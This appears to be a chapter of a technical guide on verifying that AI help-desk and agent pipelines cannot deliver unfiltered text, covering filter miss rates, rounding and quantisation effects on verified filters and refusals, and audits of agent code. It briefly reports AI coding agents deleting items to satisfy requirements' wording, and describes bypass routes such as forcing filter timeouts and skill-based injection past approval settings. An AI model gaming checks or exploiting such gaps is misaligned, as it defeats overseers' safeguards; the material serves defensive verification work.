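### Combining error rates across paths and filters

The analysis can use a measured miss rate if the fact recorded at each stage is an upper bound *m* on the probability that a harmful text gets that far. Where two paths meet and an attacker can choose between them, the join is the larger of the two bounds. A filter with a miss rate of at most *δ* replaces *m* with the smaller of *m* and *δ*.

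At the help desk, every message starts with *m* = 1. If the input filter misses 1 per cent of harmful messages, *m* is 0.01 on its normal exit. On the timeout exit, *m* stays at 1 because the filter has not classified the message. When the two paths meet at stage 4, the join is 1, so the analysis provides no guarantee about harmful messages at the model.

The average looks much better. If 0.1 per cent of harmful messages take the timeout route and the rest go through the filter, the overall miss rate is

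0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 1.1%.

This is a fair description of accidental harm if timeouts are that rare for harmful messages. But someone who discovers that very long messages make the filter time out can use the unfiltered path every time. The company wouldn't learn about this from a dashboard that shows 1.1 per cent.

If three filters in series each miss 1 per cent of harmful texts and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same text is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the errors aren't independent, the joint miss rate could be as high as 1 per cent, because all three filters might miss exactly the same texts. The transfer function therefore uses the smallest of the filters' miss rates, not their product.

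Even partial dependence between filters can make the calculated joint miss rate far too low. Suppose each of three filters misses 1 per cent of harmful texts, and half of those misses are texts in a language that none of the filters handles. All three then miss at least 0.5 per cent of harmful texts, which is 5,000 times the one in a million calculated by assuming independence. Filters that share a base model or training data are likely to have such common weaknesses.

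A company can justify multiplying its filters' miss rates without assuming independence if it calibrates each later filter on harmful texts that the earlier ones missed. If the first filter misses at most 1 per cent of harmful texts, and the second misses at most 1 per cent of those, together they miss at most one in 10,000. But it is difficult to find enough examples. Calibrating the second filter at 1 per cent takes at least 99 harmful texts that got past the first. If the first filter misses 1 per cent, the company would need about 9,900 harmful texts to find those 99, and about 990,000 to calibrate a third filter in the same way. The result would still apply only to traffic like the examples.

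Extra filters on the main path do not protect the unfiltered path. Even if they caught every harmful message on the main path, the average miss rate would fall from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who can force a timeout would still always succeed. Refusing messages after a timeout would leave the average at about 1 per cent but close the unfiltered path.

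## Whether the result holds for the deployed copy

A proof or a measured miss rate applies to one version of a filter, but the company may deploy another. When people talk about "the filter", they can mean any of three things:

- The *mathematical network* is the function that the layers and weights define on real numbers. It involves no rounding.
- The *stored weights* are the numbers in a file. A compressed copy has different numbers, so it defines a different mathematical network.
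- The *running service* loads the file, turns each text into numbers, computes scores on particular hardware and converts them into verdicts.

Most neural network verifiers prove properties of the mathematical network, which has no rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. A calibrated miss rate applies to the service that produced the calibration scores, including its rounding. Comparing file hashes can confirm only that the stored weights are the same. A coverage proof under the havoc assumption doesn't depend on the weights.

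### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually do a network's arithmetic in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision uses 32 bits per number and keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next it can represent is 16,777,218.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as an example. In single precision, the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴, which gives 0. Double precision has enough digits to give the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first.

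A network adds up many products in each layer, and a graphics processor splits these sums among parallel units. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The filter's score for a help-desk reply can therefore change slightly depending on how many other replies the service is checking at the same time.

Compilers rearrange and merge a network's operations to make it faster, which causes similar differences. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) compared ordinary models with their compiled versions and found maximum differences between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and the predicted labels never changed. Differences this small matter only if two scores are almost equal or something in the network amplifies them.

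### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output of the mathematical network, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. When the order of operations can vary, the same input can produce different outputs, and the property has to hold for all of them.

Interval analysis can produce bounds that exclude the service's actual output if the verifier and the service perform the same arithmetic in different orders. Suppose a verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 in single precision and gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic. If the service computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ instead, it gets 0, which lies outside the interval. A verifier that followed the service's order would round the intermediate result outwards to [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and get [0, 2], which contains 0.

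Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the service, but that it can lose this soundness when the order is unknown or varies. Relational methods such as DeepPoly have the same weakness, because they also add numbers in some order to compute their final bounds.

To test existing tools, the researchers altered a small network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. The altered versions got 98.11 per cent of test images right in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. One version scored 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten, using the same library and graphics processor.

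The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four kinds of altered network. The verifiers included DeepPoly and β-CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 winner.

| What the altered network responds to | Configurations that detected the problem |
|---|---|
| Numeric precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy case | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

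The researchers attribute the four successes in the harder case to luck, because those tools aren't guaranteed to cover every order of operations. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because listing every possible order in a complex service is very hard.

Because the researchers designed these networks to mislead verifiers, the results don't show how often an honestly trained network fails. They are more relevant to a company that downloads a filter from a stranger and relies on the proof that came with it.

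### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray also looked for failures in ordinary networks, studying certificates based on a Lipschitz bound, *L*. Such a certificate compares the winning class's score with each of the others. A change of size *ε* in the input can reduce the winner's lead *m* over another class by at most *L* × *ε*, so the winner stays ahead of that class whenever *m* > *L* × *ε*.

A search of three image classifiers found cases where rounding made a certificate false, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less in the input. It found none at the sizes researchers normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3. When Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger, the search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates for ordinary test images on the three models.

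To rule out such failures, Murray subtracts two error bounds from the lead and certifies an input only if

*m* − *L* × *ε* − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0.

The lead *m* is now the one that the floating-point network shows on the original input. The argument has three steps:

1. The lead in exact arithmetic is at least *m* − *E*₁, where *E*₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the original input.
2. Changing the input by at most *ε* reduces the exact lead by at most *L* × *ε*.
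3. Running the changed input in floating point can reduce the lead by at most another *E*₂, which bounds the effect of rounding for every input within *ε*.

For example, if *m* is 0.50, *L* × *ε* is 0.40, and the error bounds are 0.03 and 0.04, a lead of at least 0.03 remains, so the certificate holds.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of additions with the most extreme result is computationally intractable. Murray's method avoids this search because its error bounds hold for every order. But these bounds are loose, so the method certifies fewer inputs. Running the same network in double precision before deployment and measuring how far the single-precision results differ tightens them.

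| Data | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, single precision | Certified, single precision with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle-physics data (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of the input, not the size of the network. Rounding errors grow with input size, and the photos are large compared with the change the certificate has to cover. A network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters.

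ERAN, an older tool that includes DeepPoly, also has a mode that accounts for floating-point rounding. On CIFAR-10, the share of images it both certified and classified correctly fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent, even though the comparison undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. With measurements, Murray's share fell from 35.95 to 27.52 per cent.

Murray's theory assumes standard rounding and covers plain feed-forward networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, add no rounding error. It does not yet cover merged operations, specialised hardware or the residual connections that transformers use. The method certified nothing at 16-bit precision, and many chat models use 16-bit numbers even before compression. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is written in unverified Python.

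Fixed-point arithmetic is another way to avoid the ordering problem. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Sums are exact as long as they stay within range, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Rounding happens only when a result, such as a product, falls between two steps. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness because its rounding error has a known bound.

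The service must use fixed-point arithmetic, and no value may go out of range. With 16 bits and a step of 1/256, the range is only about −128 to 128, and a wider range needs a coarser step or more bits. Rounding each of 1,000 products separately could change their sum by almost 2, while adding the exact products and rounding once changes it by at most 1/512. Szász and colleagues don't measure how much the method reduces accuracy or speed.

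### When a margin is large enough

A proof about one copy can also cover another if the difference between their outputs has a small enough bound. Suppose a filter computes one score for "accept" and one for "reject", and a proof shows that "accept" leads by at least 0.30 for every input in a set *X*. If each score in the deployed copy differs from the original by at most *δ* on *X*, then

new lead ≥ 0.30 − 2*δ*.

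"Accept" keeps its lead if *δ*, the most that either score can move, is less than 0.15. For example, if both scores moved by 0.14 in the worst directions, 0.80 and 0.50 would become 0.66 and 0.64, and the verdict would stay the same. Moves of 0.15 could produce a tie at 0.65. If a proof shows that "accept" leads but not by how much, it doesn't guarantee the same verdict for a copy whose scores differ at all.

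If the filter compares a single score with a fixed threshold, only the score can differ in the deployed copy. If the original's score is at least 0.30 below the threshold and the copy's score differs from it by less than 0.30, the copy's score is also below the threshold.

A calibrated miss rate can carry over in a similar way. Suppose the original filter blocks texts with a danger score of at least 0.60, and the copy's scores differ from the original's by at most 0.05. If the copy blocks texts that score at least 0.55, it blocks every text that the original blocked, so its miss rate is no higher. It may also block more harmless texts. If the company still has the calibration examples, it can avoid this extra blocking by running the copy on them and choosing a new threshold.

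The bound *δ* has to hold for every input the proof covers. The largest difference found in 10,000 tests can't serve as *δ*, because another input could produce a larger one. *ProCerDCL* (2026) makes this point about compiled models, which can agree with the original on a test input and disagree after a change to that input too small to notice. The paper proposes a probabilistic check that samples inputs. If both versions agree on about 3,000 independent random inputs, a company can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs drawn the same way, though an attacker can look for those exceptions.

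Some tools bound how much a network's outputs can differ from those of a compressed version, though Murray notes that they usually assume exact arithmetic for both. The company then needs another bound for rounding in the service. If compression changes each score by at most 0.10 and rounding changes it by at most another 0.01, the total change is at most 0.11, which is still below 0.15.

### How quantisation changes refusals

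*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights, and takes about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. This changes the weights much more than ordinary floating-point rounding does, and for chat models researchers have mostly measured the effects rather than proved limits on them.

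Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies, using main tests fixed in advance. On 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent before quantisation and 34.8 per cent afterwards. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop in compliance doesn't mean that it had become better at recognising harm.

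Quantisation had the opposite effect on another model, Qwen2.5-3B, when the researcher supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. A judge model classified the continuation as harmful in 18.0 per cent of cases before quantisation and 24.2 per cent afterwards. The increase estimated from human labels was larger, at 19.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

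The 8-bit copies showed no clear change in the overall rate of harmful replies, but the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts. An 8-bit copy of a filter could therefore have the same average miss rate as the original, while a proof about how the original handles particular inputs no longer holds for the copy.

Kaya also tested whether any change as large as the 4-bit rounding error would have had the same effect. Random changes of that size had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed its effect on the model. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict how a copy will behave, and Kaya concludes that each copy has to be compared with its original.

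*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a larger audit of 51 combinations of model and numeric format. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for making 4-bit copies. A company that tested only text quality would probably have approved all nine.

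Formats with about five or more bits changed refusals by less than 3 points, according to the main judge. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and the judges were language models, so these figures don't establish a safe number of bits for other models.

The two studies found opposite changes in Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's AWQ copy, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 22.7 percentage points, while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy complied with fewer of the manipulative prompts. Both results can be right because the studies used different copies and prompts.

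Other studies found smaller effects. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusals of openly harmful requests stayed intact, which it attributes to the wide margin by which models make these decisions. A new copy may not keep its refusals, however, since Kadadekar's large drops were also on directly harmful requests. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to about 93 per cent of prompts in most formats, but one conversion produced invalid output 99.8 per cent of the time. Invalid output is easier to notice than a drop in refusals from a model that still writes well.

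The model's behaviour can also change while the weights file stays the same. A language model keeps intermediate results for earlier words in the *KV cache*, which the service can quantise to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that this can change whether a model refuses a request, so comparing hashes of the weights would not reveal the cause.

### How quantisation changes a classifier's verdicts

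There is less evidence about safety classifiers. The closest evidence comes from reward models, which score replies during training, and from language models that judge replies. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that the 4-bit copy of one judge made different decisions from the original in 6.37 per cent of cases, although its accuracy differed by only 0.07 percentage points. The changes almost cancelled out, with 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, so comparing only the accuracy of the two copies would have missed them.

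For the reward models, the study measured each decision's margin in units of the typical error from quantisation. Between 88.9 and 100 per cent of the changed decisions had margins below two units. This supports looking at margins, but it does not guarantee that decisions with larger margins will stay the same. One judge often changed decisions with margins of three to five units. The study's formula predicted that 23.6 per cent of that judge's decisions would change, but 37.6 per cent did.

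The choice of test data affects how many changes a comparison finds. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied compressed versions of a small decision model. The margin was below one for 4 per cent of items like the model's training data and 59 per cent of items from public datasets. Compression changed more decisions on the public data. A help desk that compared two copies of its filter only on familiar questions could therefore miss most of the changes that appear on new topics.

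### Same weights, different robot

Identical weights and model outputs can still lead to different actions. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) studies models that control a robot arm from camera images and an instruction. The model outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software uses statistics from a dataset to convert them into physical movements. This conversion is the reverse of the scaling that prepares a model's input.

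For each direction of movement, the statistics give a low value *q*₀₁ and a high value *q*₉₉, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the dataset. If the model outputs *z*, the software sends the robot

*q*₀₁ + *z* × (*q*₉₉ − *q*₀₁).

Suppose the software loads the statistics of a similar dataset by mistake. Writing *c* for the correct statistics and *w* for the wrong ones, the movement changes by

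Δ = (*q*₀₁ʷ − *q*₀₁ᶜ) + *z* × [(*q*₉₉ʷ − *q*₀₁ʷ) − (*q*₉₉ᶜ − *q*₀₁ᶜ)].

For example, if the correct range is −0.5 to 0.5, the wrong range is −0.3 to 0.9 and *z* is 0.5, the change is 0.2 + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.3. The robot should not move in this direction, but the software commands a movement of 0.3. The formula doesn't involve the model's weights, so no test of the weights can detect the error.

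Tai tested the effect on recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The software converted each movement to the standard scale with the correct statistics, then converted it back with the correct statistics, the wrong ones, or a blend of the two. It replayed the result from the same starting position. Tai kept only the demonstrations that succeeded with the correct statistics, which left 28 of 30 in one group of tasks and 26 of 30 in another.

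| Share of wrong statistics | Successes, "Goal" tasks | Successes, "Spatial" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 of 28 | 26 of 26 |
| 25% | 17 of 28 | 9 of 26 |
| 50% | 7 of 28 | 1 of 26 |
| 75% | 0 of 28 | 0 of 26 |
| 100% | 2 of 28 | 0 of 26 |

The wrong statistics came from a related dataset, which someone could easily select by mistake when copying settings. They didn't affect how the gripper opened and closed, so the failures came from the arm's movements.

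Tai's check, called ExecSpec, finds the mismatch before the robot moves:

1. Take a set of recorded movements and convert them to the standard scale with the intended statistics.
2. Convert them back with the intended statistics and again with those in the deployment.
3. Measure the distance between the two versions of each movement.
4. Report the average and largest distances, the directions most affected, and any difference in which values the software rescales.

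This requires neither the model nor a simulator. For the mismatch in the table, the average distance on the Goal tasks was 0.199, but the distance doesn't reliably predict how many tasks will fail. Another wrong set of statistics had an average distance of 0.152 and left 8 of 28 successes, while a third had a smaller distance of 0.132 and left only 5. So any unexplained difference is a reason to stop the deployment, even if it looks small.

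These tests replayed recorded movements in a simulator, and no model used the camera images to correct the robot's course. On a real robot, such corrections might prevent some of the failures, while contact with objects and the limits of the motors might cause others. Passing ExecSpec shows only that this check found no mismatch in the statistics, not that the robot is safe.

### Identifying a deployed copy

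Tai recommends recording everything that determines how a model's output becomes an action. For a text or image filter, the record should also cover how the service prepares the input and does the arithmetic.

| Part | What to record and compare |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every weights file, and the original and conversion method if the copy is quantised |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into numbered word pieces | Hashes of its vocabulary, rules and special markers |
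| Preprocessing constants | Image size, channel order, means and scales, plus the statistics that convert outputs into actions |
| Prompt template | The exact text and any values that software inserts, such as the date |
| Numeric format | The precision of the weights, the calculations and the KV cache, including group sizes |
| Runtime | Versions of the library, compiler and drivers, the hardware, and settings for batch size and order of operations |
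| Filter version | The filter's own weights, threshold, categories and written rules |

Small details can affect a comparison. Kaya kept the date in Llama's prompt template constant so that the same question would produce the same prompt every day. If the model and the filter are separate networks, each needs its own record.

The analyst should read the values from the running service and compare them with those from the version that was verified or calibrated. A configuration file shows what the engineers intended to deploy, but the service may have loaded an older file or replaced an unsupported number format with another. If an outside provider runs the model and doesn't reveal its weights or runtime, the company can record the provider's version name but can't confirm that the model behind it hasn't changed.

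## Judging a result and keeping it valid

The person who approves a release rarely does the analysis and may see only one line, such as "Verified: no reply reaches a customer unless the output filter has accepted it". A failed check comes with a witness path that anyone can inspect, but a pass looks the same whether the analyst covered the whole system or only half of it. Model checking has the same problem. According to *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, its tools give a counterexample when the answer is negative, and researchers have had to develop separate checks for positive answers.

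### Six questions for the reviewer

The order of the questions matters, because a careful analysis of the wrong property or of an incomplete graph is of little use.

1. Which property does the result concern? It should name a point, a fact and the data, and not just say "filtered".
2. Which graph did the analyst use? Ask to see it, and look for routes that the support team already knows about, such as streaming or the nightly email job.
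3. How did the analyst obtain the graph? Someone may have drawn it from memory or recorded it from a running system, or a tool may have extracted it from the source code. Each method misses different arrows.
4. What did the analysis assume about each stage? Every stage needs a rule and a reason to believe it. For ordinary code the reason is the source, and for a learned filter it is a proof or a measured miss rate, with its conditions. The havoc assumption needs evidence only for the list of permitted actions.
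5. What did the analysis leave out? The list should include files the tool couldn't read, settings outside the code, outside services, checks that ran out of time and alarms that someone dismissed.
6. Which copy did the analyst examine? Its identity record should match the running service.

The third question can change the result completely. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares three tools that extract graphs from the code of AI agents. On the same set of projects, AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges (arrows) per project. Agentic Radar found 2.5 nodes and 2 edges, and failed on 29 projects. Agent-Wiz found 4 nodes and no edges. The counts aren't directly comparable because the tools record different kinds of connection, but a graph without edges has no path that could break a rule, so many safety checks would pass on it automatically.

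### How a pass can be wrong

Arrows are often missing when software chooses what to call while it runs. Suppose the help desk loads its tools from a plug-in folder at start-up, and one of them sends text messages to customers. No line of the source code calls that tool by name, so an extractor may leave it out.

Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, studied this problem in three Java analysers. They ran programs, recorded which functions called which, and found 1,459 calls missing from the analysers' graphs. In one example, a program picks a class by a name stored in a variable. The analyser only handles names written out in full, so it drops the call without warning. The researchers added warnings where each analyser gives up, and these flagged 74 to 92 per cent of the missing calls in programs held back for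 testing.

An analyst can make the same comparison for a pipeline by logging its calls during tests and looking for any that are missing from the graph. One missing call proves that the graph is incomplete, but the graph may still be incomplete if the analyst finds none.

A pass can also be wrong because a rule overstates how much protection a check provides. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agent code that gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90. If the code calls `isinstance()`, which only confirms that a value has a certain type, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. Without other adjustments, the score falls to 0.18, and the scanner hides findings below 0.30. But dangerous and harmless commands are both text, so the type check may not have made the code any safer. An analyst can expose such a rule by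 sending the real stage an input it should stop and comparing the result with what the rule predicts.

Some properties hold trivially, which verification researchers call *vacuity*. In the standard example, which *LASA* (2025) repeats, the claim "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system that never receives a request. *LASA* also gives a test for vacuity, which replaces one part of the claim with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part has no effect on the result.

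A claim passes vacuously when part of it has no effect on the result. For example, suppose the claim is that if a refund exceeds $50, a manager has approved it. Replacing the approval condition with "true" makes the claim always pass, and replacing it with "false" turns the claim into "no refund exceeds $50". If that version also passes, the approval step did not affect the result, perhaps because the extractor missed the refund tool. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier report that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that this always points to a real problem.

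A claim about every item on a list is easier to satisfy when the list is shorter. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), five AI coding agents tried to satisfy the wording of requirements while defeating their purpose. In three unrelated tasks, they deleted the offending item instead of repairing it. Similarly, the claim "every listed tool has an approval step" would pass if someone removed the refund tool from the list but left it running.

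Finally, the graph may omit an outside service. If the company's delivery provider translates replies for customers abroad, the filter never checks the text those customers read. As with the PocketFlow proof, the pipeline's credentials and network connections can reveal such services, and so can the company's invoices. Each service needs a stage in the graph or a reason it can't affect the property.

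### Planting a known defect

The most direct way to test an analysis is to break the pipeline on purpose and see whether the analysis notices:

1. Copy the pipeline and confirm that the unchanged copy passes.
2. Make one change that breaks the property, such as removing the output filter.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including the step that extracts the graph.
4. Confirm that it reports a violation and that the witness path goes through the change.
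5. Undo the change and try the next defect.

The change should be made in the code or the settings, because deleting a stage from a finished graph tests only the fixed-point calculation, which is usually the most reliable part.

Take the repaired help desk, where timeouts lead to a refusal and stage 6 holds back streamed text. A set of defects might look like this:

| Planted defect | What the analysis should report |
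|---|---|
| Remove the output filter | An unaccepted reply at stage 7, by the path 1-2-3-4-5-7 |
| Switch the filter to log-only mode | A reply at stage 7 that the filter has examined but may have rejected |
| Send timed-out requests on to the model | An unchecked message at stage 5, by the path 1-2-4-5 |
| Shorten the reply after the filter | A reply at stage 7 that the filter might no longer accept |
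| Load a plug-in that texts customers | A new route to the customer that bypasses stage 6 |

If two filters cover the same path and either is enough, removing one shouldn't cause an alarm. The analyst then has to remove both.

*Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021) used this method to plant 54,936 data leaks in 15 Android apps and test analysers that were supposed to find them. It traced the missed leaks to 12 new flaws in two analysers, in addition to 13 that the researchers had found earlier. The original study, *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (2018), found that a tool built on another tool's code inherits all of that tool's flaws. A second tool is therefore a weak check on the first if they share an engine.

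The position of a defect matters as well as its type. *μSE* (Ami, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) offers four schemes for choosing where to plant a leak. Testers can also write the same code in different ways. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reports 12 missed defects and two false alarms in three common analysers, found by rewriting programs into equivalent forms. For the help desk, an analyst could write the streaming shortcut first as a direct call and then through a helper function, and check that the analysis reports both.

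When the analysis misses a planted defect, the next step is to find out where it failed. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) applies a standard chain of three conditions to each surviving fault: the check has to reach the faulty code, the fault has to change some intermediate result, and that change has to reach the final verdict. If the analysis never reached the code, the graph is probably incomplete. If it reached the code but the facts stayed the same, the stage's rule is probably wrong.

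Static analysis needs only one run per defect, but tests that run the model may need several. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs each test three times and takes the majority result. For safety, it counts a defect as caught only if the altered workflow successfully makes a tool call that the original specification forbids. The majority rule makes sense for deciding whether a test reliably catches a defect, but when testing the real product, one forbidden call is enough to refute the claim that the property holds on every path.

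An analyser that finds every planted defect may still do poorly on real code. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) planted 42 faults in agent configuration files, and the tool found all of them with no false alarms on the ten unmodified files. Liu then checked 50 of the tool's error reports on real configurations. Of these, 23 were false, because Python code or an environment variable supplied the setting that the file lacked. When the tool also read the Python code, it dropped 22 of the 23. Its rules were right, but it had read only part of the system. An analyst who reads only configuration files could miss an arrow for the same reason.

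### Code analysers on real agents

A reviewer may also receive the output of a ready-made code analyser. These tools mostly look for risky code and don't prove coverage, so their figures need careful reading.

In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) ran the tool AgentSecGraph on 67 repositories of agent code. It found 23,866 places where the code might perform a sensitive operation, such as running a command, writing a file or using the network. For 41.15 per cent of these, it found evidence that an input, such as a parameter the agent fills in, might influence the operation. For 12.88 per cent, it found a possible guard, such as a list of permitted values.

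The 41.15 per cent includes many things agents are supposed to do, so it isn't a vulnerability rate. A coding assistant, for example, has to write files whose names and contents come from the user. The tool follows values only over short distances and can miss a connection, so the other 58.85 per cent aren't necessarily safe. It found evidence of influence for 84 per cent of file writes but less than 2 per cent of browser actions, and Cui warns against reading such differences as differences in risk.

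The figure for guards is just as easy to misread, because a possible guard may be too weak to stop anything, and an operation without a visible guard may have one in another file. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours by targeted tests and source inspection. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on use. Cui didn't choose the 22 at random, so one in 22 isn't a vulnerability rate either.

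Other studies have measured *recall*, the share of known faults that a tool finds, and *precision*, the share of its reports that are correct. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and adds rules, called ClawAudit, to two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an older analyser, LLMSmith, on four agents.

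| Tool | Known faults found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 | 40 of 46 |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 145 of 217 | 3 of 25 |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 163 of 217 | 3 of 25 |
| LLMSmith | 5 of 20 | 5 of 333 |

Agent Audit's 95 per cent recall and 87 per cent precision come from 22 code samples that its developers assembled. It tracks data only within a single function, so it could miss a connection between a filter in one function and a delivery call in another.

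ClawAudit's recall and precision figures come from different tests. The researchers measured recall on faults that OpenClaw disclosed after the rules were finished, which is a fair test of whether the rules apply to new faults. But they counted a fault as found if the scanner reported anything in a file that the later repair changed, even if the report concerned something else. They measured precision on OpenClaw's current code, where each scanner produced at least about 3,500 reports. They spread their sample of 50 reports across the rules, and none of the sampled reports from the rules that produced the most reports were correct. The share of correct reports overall could therefore be even lower than 12 per cent.

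Some faults have no visible pattern. If a list of blocked addresses lacks an entry, the code looks exactly like correct code, and a scanner has no record of what the list should contain. In ClawAudit, Semgrep detected only 37.5 per cent of such faults and CodeQL 50 per cent, even with the generous counting.

Twenty-one of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries, including the one for command injection, did not finish within four hours on the OpenClaw code. The correct result for the command injection query is "unknown", even though "no command injection found" would be literally true.

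Giving the audit to a general coding agent doesn't make it easy. When Hou and colleagues tried one on their search for endless loops, it found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases, raised many extra alerts, and ran into time or error limits in 75 projects.

### From candidate paths to confirmed faults

Wang and colleagues show that static analysis can find many more possible paths than testing confirms as real faults. They studied *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to teach an agent a new task. Their static analysis of 11 agents found 1,566 call paths through which a skill's content might reach a sensitive operation. They then ran the agents with harmless test skills that contained a unique marker. The runs reached 1,150 of the paths, and on 104 of those, the marker reached the operation and the researchers verified a harmful effect.

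About 7 per cent of the candidate paths led to confirmed faults. The other 1,462 aren't proved safe, because the runs never reached 416 of them and each group of paths was limited to 15 minutes or eight rounds of changes. A static proof would have had to rule out each path.

When the researchers sent the same instructions as an ordinary message instead of an installed skill, only 33 of the 104 faults reappeared, so a team that tested only the chat window would have missed most of them.

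Wang and colleagues ran the main tests with permissive settings. They then switched on the strictest usable approval settings in the eight agents that had them. Those agents accounted for 89 of the faults, and 31 of the 89 still worked. In some of these cases, the agent took a route that skipped the approval policy, and in others the policy didn't include the operation. Agentproof's check for a human step somewhere in the graph could pass in either case.

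### Proved, refuted or unknown

If the analysis proves the property, the reviewer should file the result with its assumptions and the identity record, and give each assumption an owner who checks that it still holds. For example, if the proof assumes that the cloud settings don't change, somebody needs to monitor those settings.

If the analysis gives a witness path, an engineer should try to reproduce it. A real run that breaks the property refutes the claim. The team then repairs the pipeline, reruns the whole analysis, and adds the old fault to its planted defects. If the path is impossible, the analyst records which condition in the code rules it out, so that the team can recheck the condition when that code changes.

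Everything else is unknown, including checks that ran out of time, arrows with no known destination, and witness paths that nobody has reproduced or ruled out. For a release decision, an unknown should count as a failure until the team deals with it.

A small rewrite can sometimes settle the question. Guided by reports on why calls were missing, a coding agent in the study by Rafieian and colleagues rewrote programs to remove 30 of 47 patterns that the analysers couldn't follow, while the programs kept working. If a rewrite isn't practical, there are three main options:

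| Option | How it works at the help desk | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time check | The delivery function refuses any reply without a valid acceptance from the filter | A short delay, and some customers get a refusal | A route may deliver text without calling the function |
| One enforced point | Only one gateway has the credentials to contact customers, and it runs the filter itself | Engineers must move every route, and an outage stops all replies | Someone may issue the credentials to another program |
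| Closing the path | The company removes the nightly email job | Customers lose the feature | An old copy may still be running |

A run-time check is the quickest to add, and it suits a path whose exact behaviour is hard to predict. If the check itself fails, the system must block the reply, or the failure creates another path like the timeout. The check also protects only the paths that call it, a weakness that Wang and colleagues found in some of the approval systems.

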